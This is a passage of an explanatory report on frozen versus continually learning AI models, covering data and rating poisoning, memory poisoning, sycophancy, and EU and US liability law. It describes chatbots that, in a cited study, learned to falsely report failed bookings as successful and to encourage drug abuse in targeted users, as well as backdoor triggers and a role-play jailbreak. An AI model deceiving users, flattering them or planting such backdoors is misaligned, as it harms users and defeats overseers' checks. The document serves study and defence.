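In August and early September 2025, some Claude users noticed that its answers had become worse. Anthropic traced the problem to three bugs in its serving systems, in a report summarised in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer contexts, and at the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The second occasionally made unlikely tokens very probable, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. The third came from a fault in the software that prepares programs for Google's chips, and it sometimes made the server overlook the most probable token. It was hard to reproduce because it appeared only with certain batch sizes and settings.

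Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and each bug showed different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation. Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company was still adding a model to its list of affected models on 12 September. Pinning a snapshot did not protect customers, because the servers were running the requested weights incorrectly.

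In April 2026 Anthropic traced a month of complaints about Claude Code to faults in the product around the model. They included a changed default, a caching bug and one line in the system prompt that lowered a test score by 3%, according to ice-ice-bear's *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (2026). Companies that used the API directly were not affected.

### Old versions alongside new ones

Fixed weights are necessary for a reproducible result but not sufficient. Horace He and colleagues got a thousand identical answers by keeping both the weights and the order of addition fixed, and changing either would have changed the text. A customer who needs the same behaviour next month also needs the developer to keep the servers, settings and system prompt the same.

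A developer can keep old versions available and still offer new weights to people who want them. In 2023 the code-writing programs worked better with GPT-4's March version and the Wikipedia program worked better with the June version, and OpenAI could serve both by selling both versions. Even a developer that replaced its weights every five hours could do this by saving one snapshot each quarter and keeping it for a year, which would leave only four old versions in service at a time. Customers who wanted the newest model would use the alias. The developer could charge customers for the chips that the four old versions occupy, as OpenAI sometimes does by selling dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date.

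Old snapshots miss later safety fixes. Chen and colleagues tried to get around GPT-4's refusals with a well-known trick, asking it to play an amoral chatbot. The March version directly answered 78% of their sensitive questions, and the June version answered 31%. Customers who stayed on the March snapshot for stability also kept its weaker defence against this trick.

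## What can go wrong when a model learns from its users

Users are a developer's cheapest source of training data. When our programmer points out that a function no longer exists, the company gets an accurate correction for free. But other users are careless, a few are hostile, and most eventually type something private.

Anyone who can influence a model's training data can influence the model. In live learning, where the weights change as people use the model, the public supplies that data, and a shared update changes the model for everyone. A developer should therefore hold user data back for a while and filter it before training on it.

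This argument is about the training data and leaves open how often the weights should change. A company could ship new weights every five hours, trained only on month-old sessions. How well the delay and the filter can work depends on whether they have to catch planted data, honest feedback that rewards the wrong behaviour, or private text.

### Early attacks on systems that learned from the public

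Gmail's spam filter learns partly from the messages that users report as spam or not spam, so spammers with Gmail accounts can feed it false reports. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Google's Bursztein (2018) described at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to skew the filter by reporting masses of spam as legitimate mail. He recommended limiting how much each user can contribute to the training data, running the new filter alongside the old one on the same traffic, and launching it only if it handles a fixed set of test messages correctly.

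Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter on 23 March 2016, is a more famous case but harder to interpret. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Tay was soon posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets.

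Microsoft's chatbot Tay is weak evidence about what happens when a model's weights change, although people often cite it as a model that its users taught to be racist. Many of its offensive tweets came from a "repeat after me" function, and a program can copy a phrase on request without learning anything. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft built the repeating into Tay or Tay picked it up from users. Other replies, including a denial of the Holocaust, did not come from that function. In eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a company spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Tay is good evidence that strangers will attack a public chatbot within hours.

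### How few documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs about the same number of documents to poison a model even when the training set is larger. The project, by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to write gibberish after a certain phrase, a hidden response to a trigger that security researchers call a backdoor.

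A hundred documents were not enough to create the backdoor in models of any size. With 250, it worked at every size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest model's training set.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed how often the backdoor worked. The model still refused without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the backdoor.

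A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger. Training on more clean text does little to weaken the link between the trigger and the bad behaviour, while every poisoned document strengthens it.

If a company keeps 10 million conversations for training, 250 of them are 0.0025%. Suppose that its staff read 10,000 conversations chosen at random. The chance that they see none of the poisoned ones is

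(1 − 0.000025)^10,000 ≈ 0.78

Random spot checks are a poor defence, so the company needs a filter for suspicious patterns, such as the same odd phrase in many accounts. Limiting each user's share of the training data also helps, but an attacker can get round the limit by using more accounts, which Bursztein says criminals trade on underground forums.

The main experiment used pretraining documents and tested simple behaviours, so these results don't show that 250 chats could corrupt Claude or ChatGPT. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for harder goals, such as making a model write sabotaged code. The team also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training, and in one experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Still, a developer can no longer assume that the size of a huge dataset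 is enough to protect its model.

### Poisoning through ratings

Most attackers can't insert documents into the data a company chooses for fine-tuning, but anyone with an account can rate a reply. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who could only write prompts and rate the model's replies. They simulated this attacker's ratings, mixed them with ordinary ones and trained open models with 7 billion weights on the mixture.

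In most of the experiments, 200 of the 2,000 rated examples came from the attacker. When the model then had to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal, the share of false choices rose from 5% to between 51% and 65%, depending on the version of the attack. For invented financial news, it rose from 34% to about 81%. With only 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer watching only that score would have missed the attack.

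The attack was less effective when the model had to answer in its own words. With the standard mixture, false facts mostly did not appear, and when half of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, they appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to plant, appearing in 60% of the model's solutions. The researchers suggest that strengthening something a model can already do is easier than replacing what it knows. They also repeated the attack with a second training method, judged the effects comparable and concluded that the weakness is not specific to one method. However, they report only 11% on the multiple-choice test.

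Commercial systems may have safeguards that these small models lacked, and developers combine ratings with other signals. But the experiment shows that ratings can change more than a model's tone.

### Drift without an attacker

Honest users can also teach a model to behave badly, as in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's hypothetical example of an assistant called CodeBot. Suppose 95 of every 100 people who object to a refusal have a good reason for their request. Giving in pleases all 100, so training on user satisfaction teaches the model to help the other five as well.

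Flattery can spread by the same route. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives the condition under which training on human preferences makes a model more agreeable:

share of flattering replies among the highest rated > share among all replies

Training a model on ratings can teach it to flatter users, even if raters only slightly prefer flattery, because repeated training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. For example, if 30 of a model's 100 replies endorse a user's mistake, but five of the ten best-rated replies do, then training towards the best-rated ones moves the model from endorsing the mistake 30% of the time towards 50%.

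Researchers disagree about how strongly people prefer replies that agree with them. Matching a user's views is among the best predictors of which reply people prefer, according to earlier work reviewed in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). But *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply to the less agreeable one in three collections of human judgments, and found gaps of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right.

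When users made mistaken moral claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. Annotators recruited from five countries to express diverse values favoured the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points. This difference matters for live learning because the Arena voters are much more like the people whose clicks a live system would learn from.

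Real user feedback is also noisy. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a logged conversation in which a user got a model to break its safety rules and then praised the result. Training that counted this praise as success would have reinforced the rule-breaking.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, the chatbot's travel-booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see the failure. The chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users asked for support in harmful habits such as drug abuse, and the chatbot learned to encourage them because they rewarded it for doing so.

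The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second scenario reward this encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, but gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

The obvious remedies worked only in part. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harm, but it did improve the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario it stopped the false reports, but the chatbot then more often steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

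The scenarios rewarded bad behaviour by design, and the vulnerable users were easy to recognise. The experiment therefore shows what training does when such users exist, not how common they are. A milder form of the problem reached the public in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

A model can still learn flattery when an automated judge replaces its users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write scoring rules for 20 desirable qualities that they suspected of encouraging flattery. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small model under each set of rules and under its opposite, then tested how often it wrongly agreed with users. It did so 39.9% of the time on average under the original rules and 36.9% under the opposite ones. The gap grew throughout training,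 from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 3 after 1,000. The effect is modest, and 20 qualities picked at random gave gaps in both directions. A model can also learn to game rewards based on what users do with its work, as Cursor found with its Composer model.

### Private text in shared weights

A filter for false or harmful content won't catch text that is true and harmless but private. If a salesperson pastes a customer's phone number into a chat and the company trains on it, the model becomes slightly more likely to produce those digits after the words that preceded them. If a stranger later types something similar, the model may complete it with the same number. A note in the salesperson's memory file can't reach strangers this way, because the software loads it only into the salesperson's own context.

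A secret that users mention only once probably has little effect on the model. But a firm's name for a secret project may appear in hundreds of its sessions, and in experiments by Souly and colleagues, models learned a meaningless association from 250 documents among billions of tokens. Software can remove phone numbers and passwords fairly well because they have a recognisable form, but a business plan written in ordinary prose is harder to detect.

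A model can reveal private information without repeating it. Bursztein describes an attack in which outsiders train imitation models to work out whether a particular record was in the original's training data. If the data came from cancer patients, confirming that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. A defence called PATE divides the records among many models, combines their votes and adds random noise, so that no single record can change the result much. The same protection would suppress any lesson that only one customer supplies, such as its rule for naming files, so PATE is a poor fit for a model meant to learn from individuals.

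Deleting what a model has learned is much harder than deleting a note. A learned fact is spread across many weights that are also used for unrelated tasks, so engineers can't identify which weights to remove. This matters where data protection law gives people a right to erasure.

The company could train the model to stop repeating the fact, but the fact may remain in its weights. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues with invented people, a model that seemed to have forgotten nearly everything recovered it after brief training. A filter on the model's output hides the fact from users but doesn't remove it from the weights.

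The dependable way to remove data from a model is to return to a checkpoint from before the model saw it and train again without it. If the company updates its weights every five hours, it will make 144 more updates in the next 30 days. Repeating them all would cost about $9.9 million, at the $68,500 assumed earlier for a very small update. A single combined run might be cheaper, but either way the company needs the other sessions it trained on. If its privacy policy has made it delete them, the retrained model will also lack what the old one learned from them.

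### Frozen models learn from users too

Freezing a model doesn't remove these risks entirely, because developers already train on user data between releases. A planted conversation can sit in a log for months and then be used to train the next model, and training on user ratings can make a model flatter its users whether releases are yearly or weekly.

Frozen models can also become more flattering without any training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models by placing a one-paragraph description of the user just before a question. The rate of wrongful agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini.

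Attackers can also poison the notes. Microsoft (2026) found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries hidden in "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. When someone clicks the button, the hidden prompt instructs their assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. These companies were trying to promote themselves, but fraudsters could use the same method.

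In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues planted false facts about a user in documents and web pages that the assistant read. In the worst cases, assistants based on GPT-5.5 stored the false memory 99.8% of the time, and those based on Kimi-K2.6 did so 95% of the time. The memory could then stay unused until a later conversation made it relevant. For the attack to succeed, the assistant must also retrieve the memory and act on it. But existing defences protect only partly, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), and the assistants that save and reuse notes most readily are both the most useful on long tasks and the easiest to poison.

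| | Poisoned memory file | Poisoned shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | One document or link that the user opens | Probably hundreds of examples in the training data |
| Whom it reaches | One user, or a team that shares notes | Everyone who uses the model |
| How to find it | Read the notes | Test the model, perhaps without knowing the trigger |
| How to remove it | Delete the entry | Restore earlier weights, clean the data and train again |

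Memory files are easier to attack than weights, but poisoned weights do more damage and are harder to repair. A company that didn't train on user data would still need to protect its users' memory files.

### What a delay adds

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the planted data first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. The defender would lose that advantage if each conversation changed the weights immediately, because the attack would take effect before anyone could inspect it. The attacker could also see the result of each attempt within minutes and adjust. If the weights changed a month later instead, each attempt would take a month to test, and the company would have that month to notice that 250 new accounts were behaving alike.

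A developer that keeps fixed versions of a model can also restore the last good one after an attacker plants conversations to poison it. This removes the poison from the weights, but the planted conversations are still in the log, and the developer has to find them before training again. If a backdoor goes unnoticed for several releases, the last good version may be very old.

Because a frozen model's weights don't change until the next release, one user also can't alter the model for everyone else before then. Someone who persuades it to say something vile affects only their own conversation, and possibly the notes saved for them.

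A developer can get all of these benefits without keeping the same weights for a year. It can update the model every few days, as long as it tests each update, keeps the weights fixed between updates, waits before training on new data and saves old checkpoints. However, some data becomes less useful during the wait. A month-old correction about a removed function is still useful, but a month-old warning about a new security hole may come too late.

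### If each user had a separate model

Per-user updates would reduce some of these risks. If our programmer's corrections went into a private adapter, a poisoned lesson would affect only the programmer, and private text could not surface in a stranger's chat unless the company also trained the shared model on it. The company could easily delete a lesson by deleting the whole adapter, but the programmer would lose everything else it had learned, because removing a single lesson is no easier from an adapter than from a full model.

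Flattery and manipulation would probably get worse if each user had their own adapter. Williams and colleagues expect this because their shared model had to work out which users would reward bad behaviour, whereas an adapter trained on one person's ratings would adjust to that person from the start. Other users' feedback would not correct it. The developer would also struggle to notice the problem, because it may appear only in conversations that the adapter's owner wants to keep private.

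## Who is responsible when a model changes after release

Developers may have a legal reason to freeze their models, which is to limit their duties and liability. A developer's duties attach to an identifiable version of its model, and a significant change can start those duties again. The developer may also be liable for what the model learns later, for example if an update teaches it to give dangerous advice and somebody is hurt.

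The evidence for this conclusion about developers' motives is indirect. A statute shows what a company risks by changing a model, but not why the company chose not to. The dates also count against law as the original cause. OpenAI was already selling dated snapshots in 2023, before the European Union adopted its two main texts on the subject in 2024 and California passed its law on frontier models in 2025. At most, these rules give developers a reason to continue a practice they had adopted for other reasons. The strength of that reason depends on the texts, which differ a good deal.

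### Liability for software that learns

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable without fault, so an injured person has to show that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless. Software now counts as a product, including AI systems used over the internet, and its developer counts as the manufacturer.

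A person can claim only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used purely for work, and the loss of private data files. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not enough on their own. Someone injured by a dangerous dose of medicine taken on a chatbot's advice may therefore have a claim, but someone who only loses money on shares it recommended does not.

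Information is not a product either, so the rules don't cover the contents of an e-book. A developer could argue that a chatbot's advice is also information. The injured person would answer that the defect is in the software that produced the advice. The text doesn't settle this question, and no court has yet had to decide it.

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. This makes sense for a kettle, because the maker has no influence over it once it leaves the factory. The new directive keeps this defence except when the defect comes from something within the manufacturer's control, namely software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification. A manufacturer that can supply updates has control, and a developer can always update a model that it runs on its own servers.

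Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A third party's part in the damage doesn't reduce this liability, so a developer still has to pay if strangers planted the conversations that taught its model to give dangerous advice.

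So developers have to answer for what a model learns after release, but also for frozen models, which stay just as much within their control. A developer that leaves a known danger in place can't use the defence about later defects if a safety update would have removed it. The preamble covers this mainly for security holes and adds that the directive doesn't oblige anyone to issue updates. Frozen models do get one protection. A product isn't defective merely because a better version has come out, so releasing a successor doesn't by itself make the old snapshot defective.

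### Which products the directive covers

The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Its first version said after 9 December, while the old rules covered products sold before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product launched that day. The EU corrected the date in May 2026.

Older products stay under the European Union's 1985 product liability rules, so their makers have an incentive not to change them. If a software update or an AI system's continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the EU treats it as newly supplied at the time of the change. A model released in November 2026 and then left alone would stay under the old rules, whose application to software was uncertain. If the developer substantially changed it in January 2027, it would come under the new rules. Each substantial modification also starts a new ten-year period for bringing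 claims. The advantage of staying under the old rules won't last long for frontier developers, who would replace such a model within a year or two anyway.

Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many were running late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the law firm's survey from about August, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along, and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress. Some countries have probably finished since. In those that haven't, an injured person generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself and has to use existing national law.

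The countries will also differ on whether they allow one defence. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers might use this defence when a model learns something unexpected, but Finland plans to keep excluding it.

### Planned and unplanned changes under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the idea that a change restarts a developer's duties. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Before selling such a system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. A system that is substantially modified counts as new and needs another assessment.

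A change counts as a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose the provider had assessed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the European think tank CERRE, shows how hard this definition is to apply. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave input to the series the paper belongs to.

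In one of its examples, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If the personnel department starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it their attendance records and adds analysis of video interviews, that is probably a substantial modification. If the department only retrains the tool from time to time on the latest twelve months of applications, that is ordinary maintenance, but it may shift results between demographic groups, and it is unclear whether it counts as a substantial modification. The same uncertainty applies if the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one.

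Under the Act, changes that the provider determined in advance, assessed and documented are not substantial modifications, even if they happen after sale through learning from users. The provider of the applicant tool could, for example, specify monthly retraining, a minimum accuracy, and a maximum gap between the selection rates for men and women. As long as the tool stays within those limits, it can keep learning without a new assessment.

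The Act therefore allows a high-risk system to change, but requires someone to predict how it will change. This is feasible for a tool with one job, but much harder for a general assistant, because nobody can list in advance what millions of users will teach it. CERRE adds that general-purpose systems usually have no original assessment for a stated purpose, so there is no baseline for judging a modification.

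CERRE also points out that the approach lets providers write the first assessment broadly so that more later changes count as planned, and that a series of small updates can add up to a large one without any of them being substantial. It suggests periodic checks of the accumulated change to address the second problem.

The problem in its hospital example is harder to fix. One system scores patients' risk before surgery, and two others use the score to advise on anaesthetic doses and to set alarms on the ward. The maker of the first system recalibrates it under an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate. The other two were tested on the old scores, so the ward alarm may now be less safe even though it has stayed frozen.

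### Feedback loops

Article 15 of the Act also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Developers must take measures against any such feedback loops that remain.

The applicant tool can reinforce its own errors. Suppose it slightly underrates people who have changed jobs often. Recruiters interview only the people on its shortlist, so few frequent job-changers get hired. If the tool is then trained on hiring records, it will underrate them even more, because few successful applicants in those records changed jobs often. The company could break this loop by also interviewing some applicants the tool ranked low and training it on those results.

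A frozen tool's bias would not grow in this way, though the tool would still treat the same people unfairly every month. The Act requires providers to control the feedback loop but doesn't forbid learning. The rule covers biased outputs in high-risk uses, so it wouldn't by itself apply to a general chatbot that learns to flatter its users.

### What applies now

None of these high-risk rules applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. CERRE reported in June 2026 that the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on the high-risk rules, including those on substantial modification.

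The postponement strongly rewards leaving a system unchanged. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is covered only if its design changes significantly after that date. A company could sell an applicant-screening tool in 2027, never significantly redesign it, and stay outside the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they don't change. This is the clearest case in EU law of a legal advantage for not changing a system, but it protects old specialised systems far more than frontier models, which developers soon replace.

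### One model through all its updates

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies under them since August 2026. Under these rules, changing a model usually does not restart a company's duties.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as starting with its large pretraining run and count anything the same company does to it afterwards, before or after release, as part of the same model. On that reading, the original GPT-4o and its five major updates would all be one model. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, and they expressly don't apply to liability law. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

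Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that keeps updating a model doesn't have to start its compliance work again with each update, but its duties continue. It has to keep the documentation current. If the model may pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the developer must also assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life. The Commission suggests combining ongoing measures with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before important decisions. A model that learned every hour would still be one model in law, but its developer would have to show that these checks kept up with the changes.

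A different test applies to a company that modifies someone else's model. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025), the company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Its duties then cover only the modification. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach this level, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

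For Llama 3 70B, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, a third would be equivalent to training on 5 trillion. An outside company that fine-tuned it on a billion tokens every five hours would need nearly three years to reach that amount, even if regulators added all the rounds together. A company that trains an open model heavily, as Cursor did with Kimi 2.5, might reach the threshold much sooner. Small changes that weaken refusals would still fall below it, and below the developers' own compute triggers.

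### American rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. When a developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, it must publish a transparency report describing the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

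SB 53 largely leaves it to companies to decide what "substantially modified" means. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. A company that updated its weights every five hours could set a threshold that its routine updates don't reach, but it would then have to follow its published framework, because the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law makes large changes more work for developers, but it requires no official approval, and a report is a small burden compared with the cost of training.

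New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to amend it along the lines of California's law. The act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety measures and report serious incidents within 72 hours. If its trigger follows California's, as the agreement implies, it will give developers the same mild incentive. The federal arrangement for officials to examine models before release is officially voluntary, and it is also easier to run with a fixed version.

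American law can deal with learning more directly, as it does for medical software. Since a 2022 change in the law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The plan describes the maker's intended changes and the method for making and testing them, and it assesses their risks and benefits.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new types of scanner, set a minimum detection rate on a fixed set of test scans, and state how the company will withdraw an update that falls short. The company can then release every update that follows the plan without a new application. FDA guidance allows updates to happen automatically and to differ between hospitals, so a plan can in principle cover a device that adapts to each site.

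The FDA's plans and the EU's allowance for planned changes both let a product learn after release if its maker can say beforehand what it will learn and how to test it. The FDA advises makers to keep the changes few and specific. Makers of stroke-detection software can do this, but makers of a general chatbot can do it only for narrow updates, such as refreshing its knowledge of software libraries.

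### Erasing a person from the weights

European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent on which a company relied. The company normally has a month to act on a request and can take two more if the case is complex. It can easily delete a conversation from a log in that time, but would find it difficult to remove what a model learned from the conversation.

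Regulators have disagreed about whether weights contain personal data. The Hamburg data protection authority argued in 2024 that language models don't store it, so a request for erasure would apply to the training records and the model's output, but not the weights. That December the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, took the stricter view that regulators must decide case by case, and that a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant. If a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators may be able to order it to delete the model.

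Freezing a model doesn't exempt the company from any of this, but it limits how much the problem grows. A frozen model takes in no data from new people until the next release, and by then the company can remove the records of anyone who has objected. If the weights change every five hours, the model may have learned from a conversation long before its author asks the company to remove it. Waiting a month or two before training on conversations would let the company honour many of these requests first.

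### Laws written for a finished model

In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025), a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that learning after release would strain regulation in general. Rules like SB 53 and the AI Act use training compute to decide which models to regulate, but if a model can gain abilities from its users, its compute at release becomes a poor guide to what it can do. And if each user's copy develops separately, there will be at least as many models as users.

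Liability would also be harder to assign. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that prevents its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent who uses it for a long time unintentionally teaches it to discriminate against clients. The agent caused the change but doesn't know enough to notice or prevent it, and the developer, which does, no longer controls the model. Today AI companies have both the knowledge and the control, which makes them an obvious target for regulation. Some scholars would rather regulate companies than individual models, but Wilf-Townsend thinks learning from users would weaken this approach too, because important changes would happen after the company had done its part.

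This argument is strong for private copies but much weaker for shared updates. A developer that collects sessions, trains on them and sends everyone the result has made the change itself, and it still has both knowledge of the model and control over it. Even for a private copy, the EU's directive partly answers the question, because a developer that hosts the copy and can update it probably still controls it. But the insurer's clients would need a different law, because the directive doesn't cover discrimination on its own.

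If weights change with every conversation, "substantially modified" is hard to apply because no single change is substantial. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative asks whether a model becomes a new version after a million interactions or ten million, and sees no natural boundary. CERRE's periodic check would help, because regulators could compare the current model with the last one assessed and ignore the changes in between. That requires a saved copy of the assessed model.

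Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring, for inspection of individual users' copies, or for limits on how developers let models change. Monitoring private copies would create a privacy problem, because a copy trained on someone's conversations may contain a good deal about that person's private life.

### Harm after six months of learning

Suppose a developer releases a health assistant to European consumers in January 2027 and updates its weights every five hours using users' conversations. In July, after nearly 900 updates, it tells a man who has missed several blood-pressure tablets to take them all at once. He does, and ends up in hospital. Suppose also that a rival's frozen assistant gives another man the same advice on the same day.

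The two men's cases differ in the evidence, but under the directive both have to prove their injury, the defect and the causal link between them. Neither has to prove carelessness.

| | Frozen model | Model that learned for six months |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the defect | Put the same question to the same snapshot many times | Find the weights that were in use that day |
| Evidence from the developer | Test results for one version | Saved weights, training records and tests for the version concerned |
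| "The defect arose after release" | Fails, because the weights haven't changed | Fails, because the developer controls the software |
| "Nobody could have discovered it" | Possible, but hard if ordinary testing would have found it | Possible, but a lack of time to test is not an excuse |

The man who used the frozen assistant can hire an expert to ask it the same question a thousand times. If it gives the dangerous answer 30 times, he has good evidence of a defect. If it never does, the developer can argue that something else caused the answer, such as a saved note or an unusual conversation, though it may also be liable for faults in the software that saves notes.

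The other man can't do this, because the public version has changed many times since July. He can ask the court to order the developer to disclose what it has. If the developer withholds relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. If it discloses everything and the case is still too complex for him to prove, he only has to show that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely. The preamble lists machine learning as a source of such complexity, and a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works inside. The developer can then try to rebut the presumption, but this is difficult if it no longer has the weights. It is unclear from the text how a court would treat a developer that had deleted them in the ordinary course of business.

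Learning after release makes the facts harder to establish, and the directive puts much of that difficulty on the developer. But the learning doesn't necessarily make a developer liable who otherwise wouldn't have been. In the United States, the result would depend on state law. Claimants there usually get less help proving their case, and courts are still working out when AI software counts as a product. SB 53 wouldn't help the injured man, because only the attorney general can enforce its penalties.

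A developer that learns from its users can protect itself by keeping every set of weights with a record of the data used to train it. Nearly 900 copies of a one-terabyte model would take up about 900 TB, or about 45 TB if the company stored only the differences at the ratio that Cursor's servers achieved. A large company could easily afford either. Private copies would need far more storage, since saving a million one-gigabyte adapters every day for six months would take about 180,000 TB.

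## Models whose weights are replaced every few hours or weeks

In March 2026 Cursor announced that it could release a new version of Composer, its coding model, as often as every five hours, training each version on programmers' reactions to the previous one. If a commercial product can do this, many of the reasons for freezing a model look weaker, though how much weaker depends on what the model learns from those reactions and what Cursor checks before each release.

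### A model that learned when to show nothing

Cursor first used the method on Tab, the small model that suggests edits as a programmer types. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key, so Cursor gets a clear verdict almost at once. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a post from September 2025, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts, showing a suggestion earns on average

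0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains from showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. At 40% the average reward is 0.15, and at 10% it is -0.15, so showing nothing is better. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, had used a separate filter to hide suggestions that seemed unlikely to be accepted. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to stop producing them.

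The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Nearly all the gain came from making fewer suggestions that programmers rejected. If they had accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions, for example, rejections would have fallen from 70 to about 49 for every hundred suggestions the old model made. Fewer rejected suggestions make the editor less distracting, but they don't show that the model learned to write better code.

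Tab has one reward for all its users. A programmer who likes frequent suggestions and one who hates interruptions get the same weights and the same threshold, whether that is 25% or another value set by the real formula.

### The five-hour loop

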